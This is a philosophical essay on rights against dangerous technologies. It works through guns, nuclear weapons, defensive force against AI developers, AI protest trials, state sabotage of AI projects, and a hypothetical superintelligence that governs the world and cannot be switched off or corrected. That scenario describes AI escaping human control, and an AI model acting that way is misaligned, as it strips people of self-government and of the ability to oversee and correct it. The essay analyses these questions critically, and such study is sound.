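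Some advocates claim that people have a *human* right to defensive arms, because a right of self-defence is of little use without the means to exercise it. McMahan's prisoners are a problem for this view, since human rights are supposed to belong to everyone. It is also unclear which weapons such a right would cover. If people are entitled to whatever protects them best, they may be entitled to machine guns, and a small country next to a large one may be entitled to nuclear weapons. Human rights treaties give the claim little support. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, mentions defence against unlawful violence only as a reason why a killing may not breach the right to life.

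Guns are also a direct test of the inference from self-defence. By Huemer's rough estimate, the United States has 2,000 gun owners for every gunshot death in a year, including suicides. A man who buys a gun therefore adds very little to the danger his neighbours face, and it is hard to argue that he wrongs them all by owning it. On the same figures, a manufacturer that supplies 100,000 owners can expect about 50 deaths a year, although it causes them less directly. So creating a technology can be a more serious threat than owning it. But some of the manufacturer's customers will save their own lives with its guns, so the right of self-defence counts both for and against making them.

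Buchanan and Stell argue in *McMahan's Hazardous (and Irrelevant) Thought Experiment* that whether the state should ban guns does not depend on whether people have a moral right to own them. Even if they have no such right, a ban might be a mistake, for instance because it would be very hard to enforce or would disarm only law-abiding people. Similarly, a duty not to create a technology is a reason to prohibit it by law, but people who propose a prohibition also have to show that it would work.

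### The second test: nuclear weapons

It is very hard to use a nuclear weapon against an attacker without killing many people who have attacked nobody. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the highest court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use one. The judges split seven to seven, and the president cast the deciding vote. The court held that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but said it could not conclude whether doing so would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

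Three of the seven judges who voted against this part of the opinion, including Weeramantry, did so because they believed that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in all circumstances, so the tied vote doesn't mean that half the judges approved of the weapons. The right to life didn't settle the question either, because the court accepted that people keep this right in wartime but held that the law of armed conflict determines which killings violate it.

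The reservation about a state's survival is another appeal to self-defence against rivals. It leaves states more room to act than individual self-defence would, because a conquered state can cease to exist while most of its citizens live. If its government fires nuclear weapons to prevent conquest, it kills foreign children, and perhaps people in neutral countries, who are all in Billy's position. The court did not decide whether a state may do this.

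The opinion was about threatening and using the weapons, not creating them. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has gone further. In 1984 it listed designing, manufacturing and possessing nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life, and said that states should prohibit them. Its *General comment No. 36* (2018) says that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life. It tells states not to develop, produce, test, acquire or stockpile such weapons, to destroy those they have, and to provide reparation to victims of their testing and use. According to InDepthNews, the committee cited the 1996 opinion and the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

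This is close to the conclusion of the inference, but it is based on the right to life rather than on self-defence. However, the committee's comments interpret the Covenant and do not bind states as the Covenant does. The Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD* reports that several nuclear-armed states argued that these weapons were outside the Covenant's scope. Under the comment, states must also carry out these duties in accordance with their international obligations, so a government that has never signed a treaty against nuclear weapons can claim that it has made no new commitment. When the UN Human Rights Committee debated the draft, one member wanted to remove the words "prima facie" because she thought they weakened the paragraph, but even she was wary of calling the existence of such weapons a war crime.

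The committee had a good reason to treat creating nuclear weapons differently from creating guns. A homeowner can fire a gun at a burglar without endangering anyone else, but almost any use of a nuclear weapon would kill innocent people on a huge scale. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, so a laboratory may grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine but may not produce it by the tonne.

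Advanced AI would have many peaceful uses, so a rule based on purpose would not forbid people to create it. General Comment 36 suggests another approach in its passage on autonomous weapons, which says that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use complies with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the creator, which would also be a sensible rule for the launch. The developer means well and his system may do everyone a great deal of good, so the case depends on what he must show before he launches it.

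### Whose right is it?

The simplest answer is that each person the technology endangers has their own claim against its creator. If eight billion people are at risk, the creator owes a separate duty to each of them.

One could also say that the right belongs to humanity as a group. A United Nations declaration of 1975, which Weeramantry quotes, warned that scientific and technological achievements can endanger the rights of "the individual" and "the group". A group right would cover losses that individuals' separate claims may miss, since extinction would destroy every language, family and country as well as every person. It also suits the case in which people survive but lose control of their world, because no individual can hold an election or pass a law alone.

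A right held by humanity as a whole should supplement the rights of its members, not replace them. Humanity's right to survive would permit a technology that killed 99% of people, provided the rest could rebuild. And since humanity can't speak for itself, a government or international body would have to speak for it, and might consent to a risk on behalf of people who object.

People not yet born are the hardest case. If humanity goes extinct, the people who would have been born later will never exist to complain about it, but future people can have complaints about other disasters. Someone who hides a bomb in a nursery with a timer set for a hundred years wrongs the children it kills, even though none of them existed when he set it.

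It is less clear that future people could complain about a launch that left everyone alive but powerless. Even a drive to the shops can change which children people have, so everyone alive a century or so after the launch would probably owe their existence to it. If their lives were worth living, they could not say it had made them worse off. Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich think that someone who acts wrongly in such a case may be liable to defensive force even though he wrongs nobody. If they are right, step 2 of the original argument is not always true, because people may sometimes use force when nobody's claim is under threat. On their view, the developer would still have a reason not to launch, but that reason would not come from anyone's rights.

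There is a better answer for subjugation. Suppose two slaves have a daughter who would never have been born if their owner had not brought them together, and her life is worth living. She still has a claim to be free, and the owner cannot defeat it by pointing out that she owes him her existence. Similarly, people born under a machine's control could have a claim not to live like that, without having to show they would otherwise have been better off. It is harder to say whether they could also hold this claim against a developer who died long before they were born. If he could foresee what he was doing to them, he seems to be in much the same position as the man with the bomb.

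### The inference without self-defence

A defender of the original argument can repair it by leaving out the permission to use force and being more careful about risk:

1. Each person has a claim that others not kill or subjugate her.
2. This claim gives others a duty not to expose her to a serious risk of either, unless she consents or the risk belongs to a justified practice that she benefits from.
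3. Creating a certain technology would expose her to such a risk, allowing for what other people will probably do with it.
4. Therefore, unless there is sufficient justification for infringing her claim, others have a duty to her not to create the technology.

This version supports a right against only some dangerous inventions. It permits kitchen knives and vaccines, and probably the manufacture of some guns under strict rules about who can buy them. It forbids a laboratory from producing a deadly virus that has no medical use, even if the scientists never intend to release it. It also counts against creating nuclear weapons, although a government may reply that without them its people would be at the mercy of an enemy that has them. For that reply to succeed, the government would have to show that the weapons also make people in other countries safer, or at least not much less safe.

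At p = 10%, the launch meets the conditions in the second and third steps, because nobody has consented and it belongs to no shared practice like driving. So everyone alive has a claim that he not launch, and he has to justify infringing it. He would have to argue that 20 more years for everyone is a large enough benefit, and that there was no safer way to get it. He cannot justify the infringement by saying that the system is not a weapon or that he means no harm.

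The people he endangers have this claim even if they cannot stop him. If he goes ahead, they may also be entitled to use force against him, but that depends on whether he is liable to it and whether it is necessary and proportionate to the danger.

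## When may force be used to stop a technology before it does harm?

Everyone has a claim against the developer that he not launch, but this doesn't settle who may stop him, or how. A tenant, for example, has a claim to her deposit, but if her landlord refuses to return it, she must take him to court and may not break into his house to get it. Locke thought that without a government anyone may enforce the law of nature, but that people give up this power when they form a society, because they are biased judges in their own quarrels. He made an exception for attacks that the law cannot stop in time. A traveller may kill a robber who threatens her on the road, because no court could bring her back to life if he killed her.

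Philosophers and lawyers usually put conditions on defensive force. The person it harms must be liable, meaning that, given what he has done, the harm does not wrong him. The force must be necessary, meaning that no gentler means would avert the danger, and proportionate to that danger. Many people add that the danger must be imminent.

### The careful driver

Much of the debate about liability concerns people who endanger others without meaning to. In McMahan's example, a careful driver has lost control of her car through no fault of her own and will kill a pedestrian unless he kills her first.

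The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan defends the culpability account, which holds that only people who are to blame for a threat are liable. The driver is not to blame, so she is not liable. Many philosophers find this too restrictive, because it seems to require the pedestrian to die for a risk that the driver took.

McMahan's responsibility account counts a careful driver as liable if she is about to hit a pedestrian. On Michael Otsuka's version, a person is responsible for a threat if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that what she is doing is dangerous. Driving is a gamble, and if it goes wrong, it is fairer for the driver to bear the harm than for the person she is about to hit. Seth Lazar objects that the pedestrian also knew that roads are dangerous when he went for a walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose phone a terrorist has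 secretly rigged to set off a bomb when he next makes a call. McMahan says the caller is not liable because he had no reason to suspect anything. But the chance that any one careful trip will kill somebody is also tiny, so the account allows the driver to be killed but not the caller because of a small difference in probability.

On Quong's rights-based account, people are liable only if they treat others as lacking rights that those others have. Suppose a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, and she takes aim at him. Her mistake is reasonable, but she is liable because she treats the twin as if he had no right not to be shot. Quong thinks the driver is not liable, because nobody has a right that others refrain from careful driving.

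These accounts also disagree about a developer who sincerely believes that launching at p = 10% is right. On the culpability account, his liability depends on how he came to believe it. If he ignored warnings because he owned shares in the company, he is probably to blame. The responsibility account seems more likely to make him liable, since he knows the launch is dangerous and nobody is forcing him to do it. But that account holds people liable for threats, and there is a 90% chance that his system would hurt nobody, so he may not pose one. A rifleman in an unjust firing squad may be liable even if his own rifle holds a blank, but he differs from the developer in that he is taking part in a murder.

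Quong's account gives the strangest result. If the developer thinks that nobody has a right against a launch this safe, he is denying a right that people have, so he is liable. If he thinks that they have such a right but that 20 more years for everyone outweighs it, he is not denying their right, so he is not liable. David Clark objects that the account excuses anyone who wrongly believes that he is choosing the lesser evil. Clark seems to be right, because it would be absurd for the developer's liability to depend on whether he prefers Thomson's theory of rights or Shafer-Landau's.

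### People who contribute a little

Most people who contribute to a risky technology will never switch it on themselves. They test software, run the payroll or buy shares, and many believe the project will do a great deal of good.

McMahan and Cécile Fabre argue that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed for it. Helen Frowe disagrees that small contributions excuse people, and the example of 110 helpers who each pour a litre of water over a drowning man supports her view. But each helper can see that somebody is being murdered. An accountant at an AI company who believes the probability of harm is one in a million is in a very different position, even if she is wrong.

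Perhaps people can be liable for joining a project even if their own work makes no difference. In a case from Saba Bazargan, Bob is the lookout for a bank robbery but falls asleep at once, and the gang would have gone ahead without him. The robbers threaten to kill a witness, and a passer-by can save her only by shooting Bob, which will make the others run away. Bazargan thinks Bob is liable because he meant to do his part in the robbery. This reasoning is harder to apply to the accountant, because a robbery wrongs people even when it goes to plan, while her company plans to benefit them. Some employees, like Carlsmith, join to make the technology safer, and attacking them could increase the danger.

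Philosophers also disagree about whether a good excuse limits what may be done to someone who is liable. McMahan thinks it does. Quong replies that if one of two muggers is under mild pressure from other people, it would be odd if his victim had to put up with more harm than the other mugger's victim. This is convincing for muggings, where the threat is obvious, but it gives no reason to think that an employee with honest but mistaken beliefs about a technology is liable at all.

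### People who have done nothing

An attack on a laboratory might also kill a cleaner, a neighbour or an employee's child. None of them is liable, so the attacker would have to justify their deaths separately, as the lesser evil. This is much harder, because they keep all their rights, like Billy, the bystander near Victor's grenade. A man attacked by a gang may kill several of its members to save himself, but saving one life would not normally justify killing even one bystander.

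A bystander may even be allowed to resist a justified act that would harm him. Suppose an engineer is about to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards a workman, who can stop her only by killing her with a grenade. Many people think he may throw it, although she is justified in turning the trolley. Frowe thinks he may not. McMahan thinks he may not kill her, but could jam the switch from a distance if that were possible. If McMahan is right, people might be entitled to prevent even the justified launch of a technology, provided they hurt nobody.

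The lesser-evil argument for killing to prevent extinction depends on predictions that nobody can make precisely enough. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so the argument can seem to permit almost anything to someone who is sure that he is reducing the risk. But if the killing makes a treaty slightly less likely, then by the same calculation he has added thousands of expected deaths to the one he caused. He has also done what he accuses the developer of doing, which is to risk other people's lives based on his own estimate.

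### Is there another way, and would it work?

Proportionality rules out some defensive force even against people who are clearly liable. If Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, Victoria may not stop her with a flamethrower. Proportionality is not the main obstacle in the launch example, because the threatened harm is death.

Necessity is a much bigger obstacle to justifying force. A defender has to compare her available options, including how likely each is to work. If killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving her and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, she may kill him. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, perhaps she is not allowed to kill him. Frowe and Kieran Oberman argue that she must also consider other ways of doing as much good. Suppose a bystander can save five people by turning a trolley onto a workman, or save a different five by turning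 another trolley onto an empty track, but doesn't have time to do both. He has to choose the empty track. On this view, someone who could reduce the risk from AI as much by campaigning for a law as by hurting somebody must choose the campaign.

Force that cannot avert a threat is not necessary either. In one of Frowe's cases, a poisoner has already given her victim a lethal dose and there is no antidote. Killing her would not save him, so Frowe concludes that the poisoner is not liable to be killed. This view seems to have the awkward consequence that a man surrounded by killers, with only enough bullets to shoot one or two of them, must die without firing. Daniel Statman replies that he may shoot to defend his honour, and Edmund Flanigan replies that futile resistance can be a fitting protest. Neither reply would do much to justify attacking a developer, because the attacker, unlike the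 surrounded man, would have other ways to protest and could make other people's situation worse.

The requirement that a threat be imminent is more controversial. Suppose a kidnapper tells a hostage that he will kill her next week, and tonight is the only time he will fall asleep within her reach. It would be unreasonable to make her wait until the danger is imminent. Many philosophers therefore think that imminence matters mainly as evidence of necessity, because people who still have time usually have other options. An opponent of AI could compare herself to the hostage and argue that once a launch is imminent, it will be too late to stop it. But unlike the hostage, she can turn to other people for help: she can talk to journalists, sue, strike, vote and lobby for a treaty.

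### Attacks on developers

A man accused of attacking Sam Altman's San Francisco home with a Molotov cocktail appeared in court in July 2026, where a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). More details about the man's mental health also emerged that day. The judge did not decide whether he was guilty.

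Whatever the facts of that case, an attack of this kind fails the conditions for defensive force on nearly every account. The harm it is meant to prevent is not imminent and may never happen, and there are still lawful ways to try to prevent it. A fire also endangers anyone else in the house or next door. Even someone who thinks the head of an AI company is liable to *some* defensive harm has to explain how burning his house would avert the threat. If he died, his company would appoint somebody else, and its competitors would carry on.

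This last point is central for some campaigners for a worldwide ban, who argue that only law can prevent extinction. They say a ban has to work everywhere because superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the world. Driving one company out of a city would not protect its residents. If one researcher gave up, another would make the same discovery a few months later, and if one company closed, others would buy the chips it would have used. In their view, stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5% of humanity.

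These campaigners accept some use of force, since every law rests on it in the end. But they think it matters a great deal that a good legal system uses force predictably. People know they won't be shot if they pay their taxes, even if the taxes are unfair. Threats come from a few sources with published rules, and anyone who follows the rules can avoid the threats. Vigilantes publish no such rules, and they frighten many people who might otherwise have supported a ban.

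Critics accept that predictable enforcement is better than vigilantism but deny that states always provide it. When the English Parliament fought Charles I, its supporters thought the king was breaking the rules. Governments have often used violence arbitrarily and suppressed the groups that could have held them to account. Critics also ask what people are supposed to do if technology companies buy enough influence to block any law.

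The objection shows that being a state is neither necessary nor sufficient for using force legitimately, but it does not justify a lone attacker's use of force. Parliament was an assembly with members, procedures and public demands that the king could have met. A man with a petrol bomb has no such standing, and his victim cannot know what would satisfy him or the next attacker.

A weakness of the campaigners' argument is that it relies heavily on violence not working. If one killing would stop superintelligence for good, the argument would give no reason to oppose it. Its factual claims are plausible, but some are better supported than others. In laboratory experiments, reading about nonviolent protests makes people more sympathetic to a cause, while reading about violent ones makes no clear difference on average. This is some evidence that violence wastes an opportunity, but weaker evidence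 that it backfires. People who oppose violence should therefore rely on rights as well. Even if an attack might work, the people it hurts may not be liable, and the attacker is not entitled to decide alone whether they are.

In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. This gap need not be hypocritical, because even a very large danger does not justify every response. The size of a danger mostly affects proportionality, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% can still think that violence is unnecessary, useless and aimed at the wrong people.

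### The necessity defence in court

Peaceful obstruction is easier to justify than violence. Two members of the protest group Stop AI, due to stand trial in January 2025 for blockades, planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses people who break the law to prevent something worse. They planned to argue that the blockades were justified because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone".

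In California, a defendant has to offer evidence that she

1. acted to prevent a significant evil;
2. had no adequate alternative;
3. did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
4. believed in good faith that she had to act;
5. had reasonable grounds for this belief; and
6. did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. Hsiung* (2026) shows how strictly judges apply the test. Wayne Hsiung co-founded an animal rights group whose members entered two poultry farms without permission and took birds they thought were suffering. He had reported the farms to the authorities, who took no action. The court held that he could not use the necessity defence, because there was no emergency. The activists had hired a vet, consulted lawyers and timed their actions for a conference. Hsiung also had not tried a procedure that requires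 a magistrate to order a search if someone complains of animal cruelty on oath.

The judges also quoted a 1985 ruling against people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile plant. The court in that case accepted that history may come to see some unlawful protests as necessary, but said that protesters "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions". Nuclear missiles could kill far more people than a poultry farm could, but this did not change the result, because the protesters had not shown that they had no lawful alternative.

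The court did reverse two of Hsiung's convictions, which required proof of specific intent, because the trial judge had not let the jury hear that Hsiung honestly believed necessity made his actions lawful. An honest mistake about necessity can therefore sometimes lead to an acquittal even when the necessity defence is unavailable. This would excuse the protester without implying that she was right to act.

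A jury considered an AI protest soon afterwards. In February 2025 Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, sat with other members of Stop AI in front of OpenAI's doors, which the protesters had chained shut. The police said they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused (San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*). On the first day of Kaufmyn's trial, the AI researcher David Krueger told supporters that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Kaufmyn said her lawyer would argue necessity and hoped to call Altman as a witness, although an earlier subpoena had failed (Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*).

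Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence, but in June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four counts. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed one count on free speech grounds (Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, and she had to serve seven. She is apparently the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest (International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026)).

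The Israeli news report *הראשונה בעולם* (ynet, 2026) said the jury convicted because it was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. That may be right, but the conviction does not show whether the judge let the jury consider necessity at all, and it sets no precedent for other courts. The offer of the pavement would have weakened her case anyway, because it gave her a lawful way to protest. After the sentence, Kaufmyn said the group was turning its attention to City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". This is sensible, but in saying it she also conceded that she had an alternative to the chain.

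### When states strike first

States are better placed than individuals to use force predictably, but a state that attacks another to stop a technology must meet similar conditions. The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before it uses force in self-defence.

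People who deny that self-defence can justify force against a distant danger usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Anticipatory self-defence, which responds to an attack that is about to happen, might meet this standard, but preventive self-defence cannot, because the danger it responds to may be years away.

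Preventive self-defence has much less support. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq, saying that Iraq would otherwise use it to make weapons, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In 2004 a panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack. It thought a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise force. The panel reasoned that if one state may strike preventively, so may every other.

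A government that used force to stop another country from launching a superintelligence would have trouble calling it self-defence. Training an AI system is not an armed attack, and a developer who hopes to give everyone 20 more years of life is not planning one. A state that was building superintelligence to rule other states would be more like an aggressor, but its rivals would still be using force before it had attacked anybody. The UN Security Council might not authorise force either, because the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are, can each veto its decisions. So a state could have a good case for stopping a launch but no lawful way to do it by force.

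In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They compared this to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect retaliation. Rival states would have reason to sabotage such a project because the state running it might use superintelligence to dominate them, or might lose control of it and kill everyone. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from trying, so ideally no state has to carry out the threat. They also recommended building data centres far from cities, to spare bystanders if a state did attack one.

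Critics doubt that this would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI research advances in many small steps, some of them secret, and governments may disagree about which step is too far. A state could therefore attack a harmless project, or wait so long for clear evidence that it acts too late. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, and governments that fear it have a reason to hide their work and hurry, which would make the technology more dangerous.

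Sabotage could also start a war. Suppose it would reduce the chance of a launch that kills everyone from 10% to 8%, but has a 3% chance of starting a war in which a billion people die. It would then prevent 160 million expected deaths and cause 30 million, a ratio of just over five to one. A consequentialist would go ahead if there were no better option. But nearly everyone killed in the war would be a bystander, and if k is ten, their rights rule out the sabotage. Sabotage that only damaged equipment and was very unlikely to lead to war would be far easier to defend.

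Some campaigners for a ban would allow military force as a last resort against a state that secretly built a forbidden data centre. They want a treaty to say so explicitly, because wars have started when one government did not take another's warning seriously. An explicit rule is better than unannounced sabotage in one important way, because every government would know the rule and could avoid attack by following it. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. Attacking a country that had not joined would normally still be illegal without Security Council approval, however many others had joined.

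## Can freedom be traded for other benefits?

A technology could take away people's freedom without killing anybody. Suppose the developer has a second system that is certain to work. It will always treat people well and will give everyone 20 more years of life, in better health and greater comfort, but it will also run the world. People may still hold elections, but the results will have no effect, and nobody will be able to switch the system off or change its goals.

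Counted in years, launching this system is pure gain. To include what people lose, suppose that a year under the system is worth only a fraction q of a year in which they govern themselves. Sixty years under it are then better than 40 years without it if

60 × q > 40

so anyone who thinks life under the system would be less than two thirds as good should refuse it. But if it offered the 1,400 years that Bostrom considers possible with superintelligence, q would have to be only 2.9%. Once freedom has a price in years, a long enough life can always pay for it. People who think freedom should not be for sale have to object to the calculation itself.

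### Is a slave with a kind master free?

Whether people under the system would be unfree depends on what freedom is. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended the view that freedom is non-interference, so a person is free to the extent that others do not stop her from doing things. He pointed out that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a great deal of this freedom. The system might allow even more, because a world with little crime or poverty would need fewer police and less tax. People might lose none of this freedom except the option of replacing the system.

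Other philosophers, such as Rousseau, hold that people are free when they make the laws they live under. A colony with a mild and honest foreign governor is unfree in this sense, and everyone on Earth would be unfree from the day of the launch. An ordinary voter would lose some control even though her vote almost never decides an election, because she can now help change the law by persuading enough other people. Under the system, the law would stay the same even if she persuaded everyone on Earth.

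Philip Pettit and other "republican" philosophers, named after the Roman republic and not a modern party, define freedom as non-domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, explain the idea with a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants. Nobody interferes with the slave, but the master could start at any time, for no reason and without penalty. On Pettit's account, one person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices and she has no control over how he uses this power, even if he is unlikely ever to use it.

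A slave with a kind master would be relieved to know for certain that the master would always be kind, but few people would think the slave then had no reason left to want his freedom. This counts against the view, which a defender of non-interference might hold, that the only thing wrong with having a kind master is the risk that he will stop being kind.

Even if the system itself did not dominate people, the developer would, because he chose its goals. He may object that the system is less like a master than like a law of nature. Gravity restricts everyone and nobody controls it, but it doesn't dominate anyone, because it has no will. If engineers could prove that the system's goals would never change, perhaps it could not interfere with people at will either. But people would still be living under the developer's decisions long after his death, as if a king had issued decrees that nobody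 could ever repeal.

### Rawls's refusal to trade

The American philosopher John Rawls makes the best-known case against exchanging basic freedoms for prosperity in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981). His first principle of justice gives everyone an equal right to basic liberties: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that make up the rule of law. A government may limit one of these liberties only for the sake of another, never for the general good. For example, it may not take away a group's political rights because the group might block policies needed for economic growth.

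Rawls says the rule holds even when the people who lose a liberty are the same people who gain from losing it. It therefore applies to the developer's second system, where everybody has the same loss and the same gain. Because of that equality, Nozick's complaint that one person suffers for the benefit of others does not apply to this system.

The rule protects only the basic liberties on Rawls's list, so a government needs only ordinary reasons for a speed limit. Rawls keeps the list short because he thinks each addition would weaken the protection of the most important liberties. A state may also regulate a basic liberty without restricting it. For example, a chairman who lets only one person speak at a time is regulating free speech, but he would be restricting it if he forbade anyone to defend a particular religion.

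Finally, liberty has priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", in which a society could establish these liberties effectively if it had the political will. Rawls thought a country did not have to be especially rich to meet this condition, and that the United States clearly met it in 1981. Americans lived to about 74 on average at the time, so the developer cannot claim that ageing makes conditions too unfavourable for self-government.

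### Hart's objection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents, religion or plans. He argued that they would put liberty first once their society was fairly prosperous. Further wealth would meet less and less urgent needs, while people would care more about pursuing their own interests and having some control over the rules they lived by.

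The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1973 that this does not follow. People might reasonably want to give up political rights that do them little good if an authoritarian government would make them much richer, and he saw no clear reason for rational choosers to forbid that trade in advance. Hart suspected that Rawls was relying on his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who would never exchange political activity for mere comfort. He also thought that laws often limit liberty for good reasons other than protecting liberty, as when they forbid publications that invade someone's privacy. And he thought Rawls had no satisfactory way to settle conflicts between liberties.

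The developer's offer strengthens Hart's first objection. A family may need a second car less urgently than its first, but someone nearing the end of her 40 years may want more time as urgently as she has ever wanted anything.

In 1981 Rawls accepted that he had not explained the priority of liberty well enough, and he openly based it on a liberal conception of the person. On this view, citizens have two moral powers, a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. The basic liberties are the social conditions they need to develop and use both. According to *What Are Basic Liberties?*, the fundamental use of the first power is to apply principles of justice to a society's basic structure and policies. People under the system would keep the second power and have 20 more years to use it. But they could discuss whether their institutions were just only as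 we discuss whether ancient Rome was, with no power to change them.

This is a good account of what they would lose, but it will persuade only those who care about being citizens. Someone who would rather be a healthy subject than a citizen has not reasoned badly. But she cannot accept the offer only for herself, because the system would rule everyone or no one.

The offer is also worse than the exchange Hart had in mind, because nobody could get their political rights back from the system. People who lose those rights to an authoritarian government sometimes regain them, as Spaniards did after Franco. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. The same objection applies to a majority vote to hand over power permanently, which would also bind people not yet born.

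### Living at someone else's discretion

The republican objection also applies to the original launch, in which the danger is death. Maheshwari and Nyholm start from two real complaints. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars Google was testing on their streets and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that the company "didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". In 2020 a cleaner in New York learned that her employers had sent her to work without telling her she might catch the coronavirus there. Neither the boy nor the cleaner was harmed, but both complaints seem justified.

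Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk on people can dominate them. This happens when their safety depends on someone who can endanger them at will, and whom they can neither control nor easily escape. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and residents there had no formal say. The cleaner could have protected herself only by risking her job.

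People object to depending on somebody else's decision, even if nobody gets hurt. Once the developer's system is ready, everyone on Earth is in this position. If he decides not to launch, they survive because he chose to spare them, much as the slave goes unpunished because his master is kind. If he launches and succeeds, they have 20 more years, but the same objection still applies. They may also have to flatter whoever has the power, or take expensive precautions against him. A government might give the developer tax breaks just to keep him friendly.

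A driver's power over pedestrians differs from the developer's power, because a driver who runs somebody over on purpose will go to prison. The threat of punishment can't restrain the developer in the same way, since a failed launch would leave nobody to punish him. Only checks that work before a launch can make his power less arbitrary.

Maheshwari and Nyholm are less clear about how strong the objection is. They say that imposing a risk that dominates people is likely to be wrong whatever the benefits. But they also suggest that domination is only a reason against an act, which benefits can outweigh, because they don't want to condemn someone who plays frisbee in a park without asking everyone he might hit. These claims are hard to reconcile. The second is more believable, but it lets the developer argue that 20 more years outweigh the domination. His argument is still weak if he could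 provide the same years under public control.

Compensation would not answer the objection, because a slave who receives wages still has a master. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend that people at risk be able to take part in the decision, contest it and hold those responsible to account, and that institutions check the power of anyone who imposes risks. For the launch, this would require at least a public body that can inspect the system, hear objections and refuse permission. The developer must also be unable to avoid that body's control by moving to another country, as the car companies avoided California's rules by moving to Arizona. Such a body would not give each person a veto, and someone whose objection is rejected may still object to the danger itself.

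The second system would need people's permission beforehand, and people would also have to be able to change its goals or switch it off later without causing a disaster. They would then still control their own world, and most of the objection would disappear.

### Giving up a technology

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) and robotics. He warned that all three might produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. Joy considered moving into space and building defensive shields, but thought that colonists might take their problems with them and that the shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant not developing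 the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by an international ban in 1972.

Joy admitted that relinquishment would take away some of people's freedom. Governments could do secret work on nuclear weapons in a few national laboratories, and bomb tests were easy to detect. But companies all over the world would want to develop the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to monitor their laboratories and online activity on an unprecedented scale. He expected strong resistance to the "loss of privacy and freedom of action". His precedent, the 1972 convention on biological weapons, shows why inspections matter. It provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly went on developing the weapons.

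In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields of research would deny treatment to millions of people with cancer and other diseases, and would drive the work underground, where terrorists might have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He accepted only "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More argued that six billion people would never agree to give up such large benefits, and that forcing them to would be a "frightening dystopia". He added that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it might not be right, because people should also value the free search for knowledge.

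More is entitled to risk his own life for knowledge, but acting on this argument would also risk everyone else's. His point about force is better, and it still partly applies to Kurzweil's milder policy. Kurzweil also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, which he expected would be very difficult to balance with privacy. Unlike Joy, he wanted to go on developing these technologies, but both thought people would have to give up some privacy.

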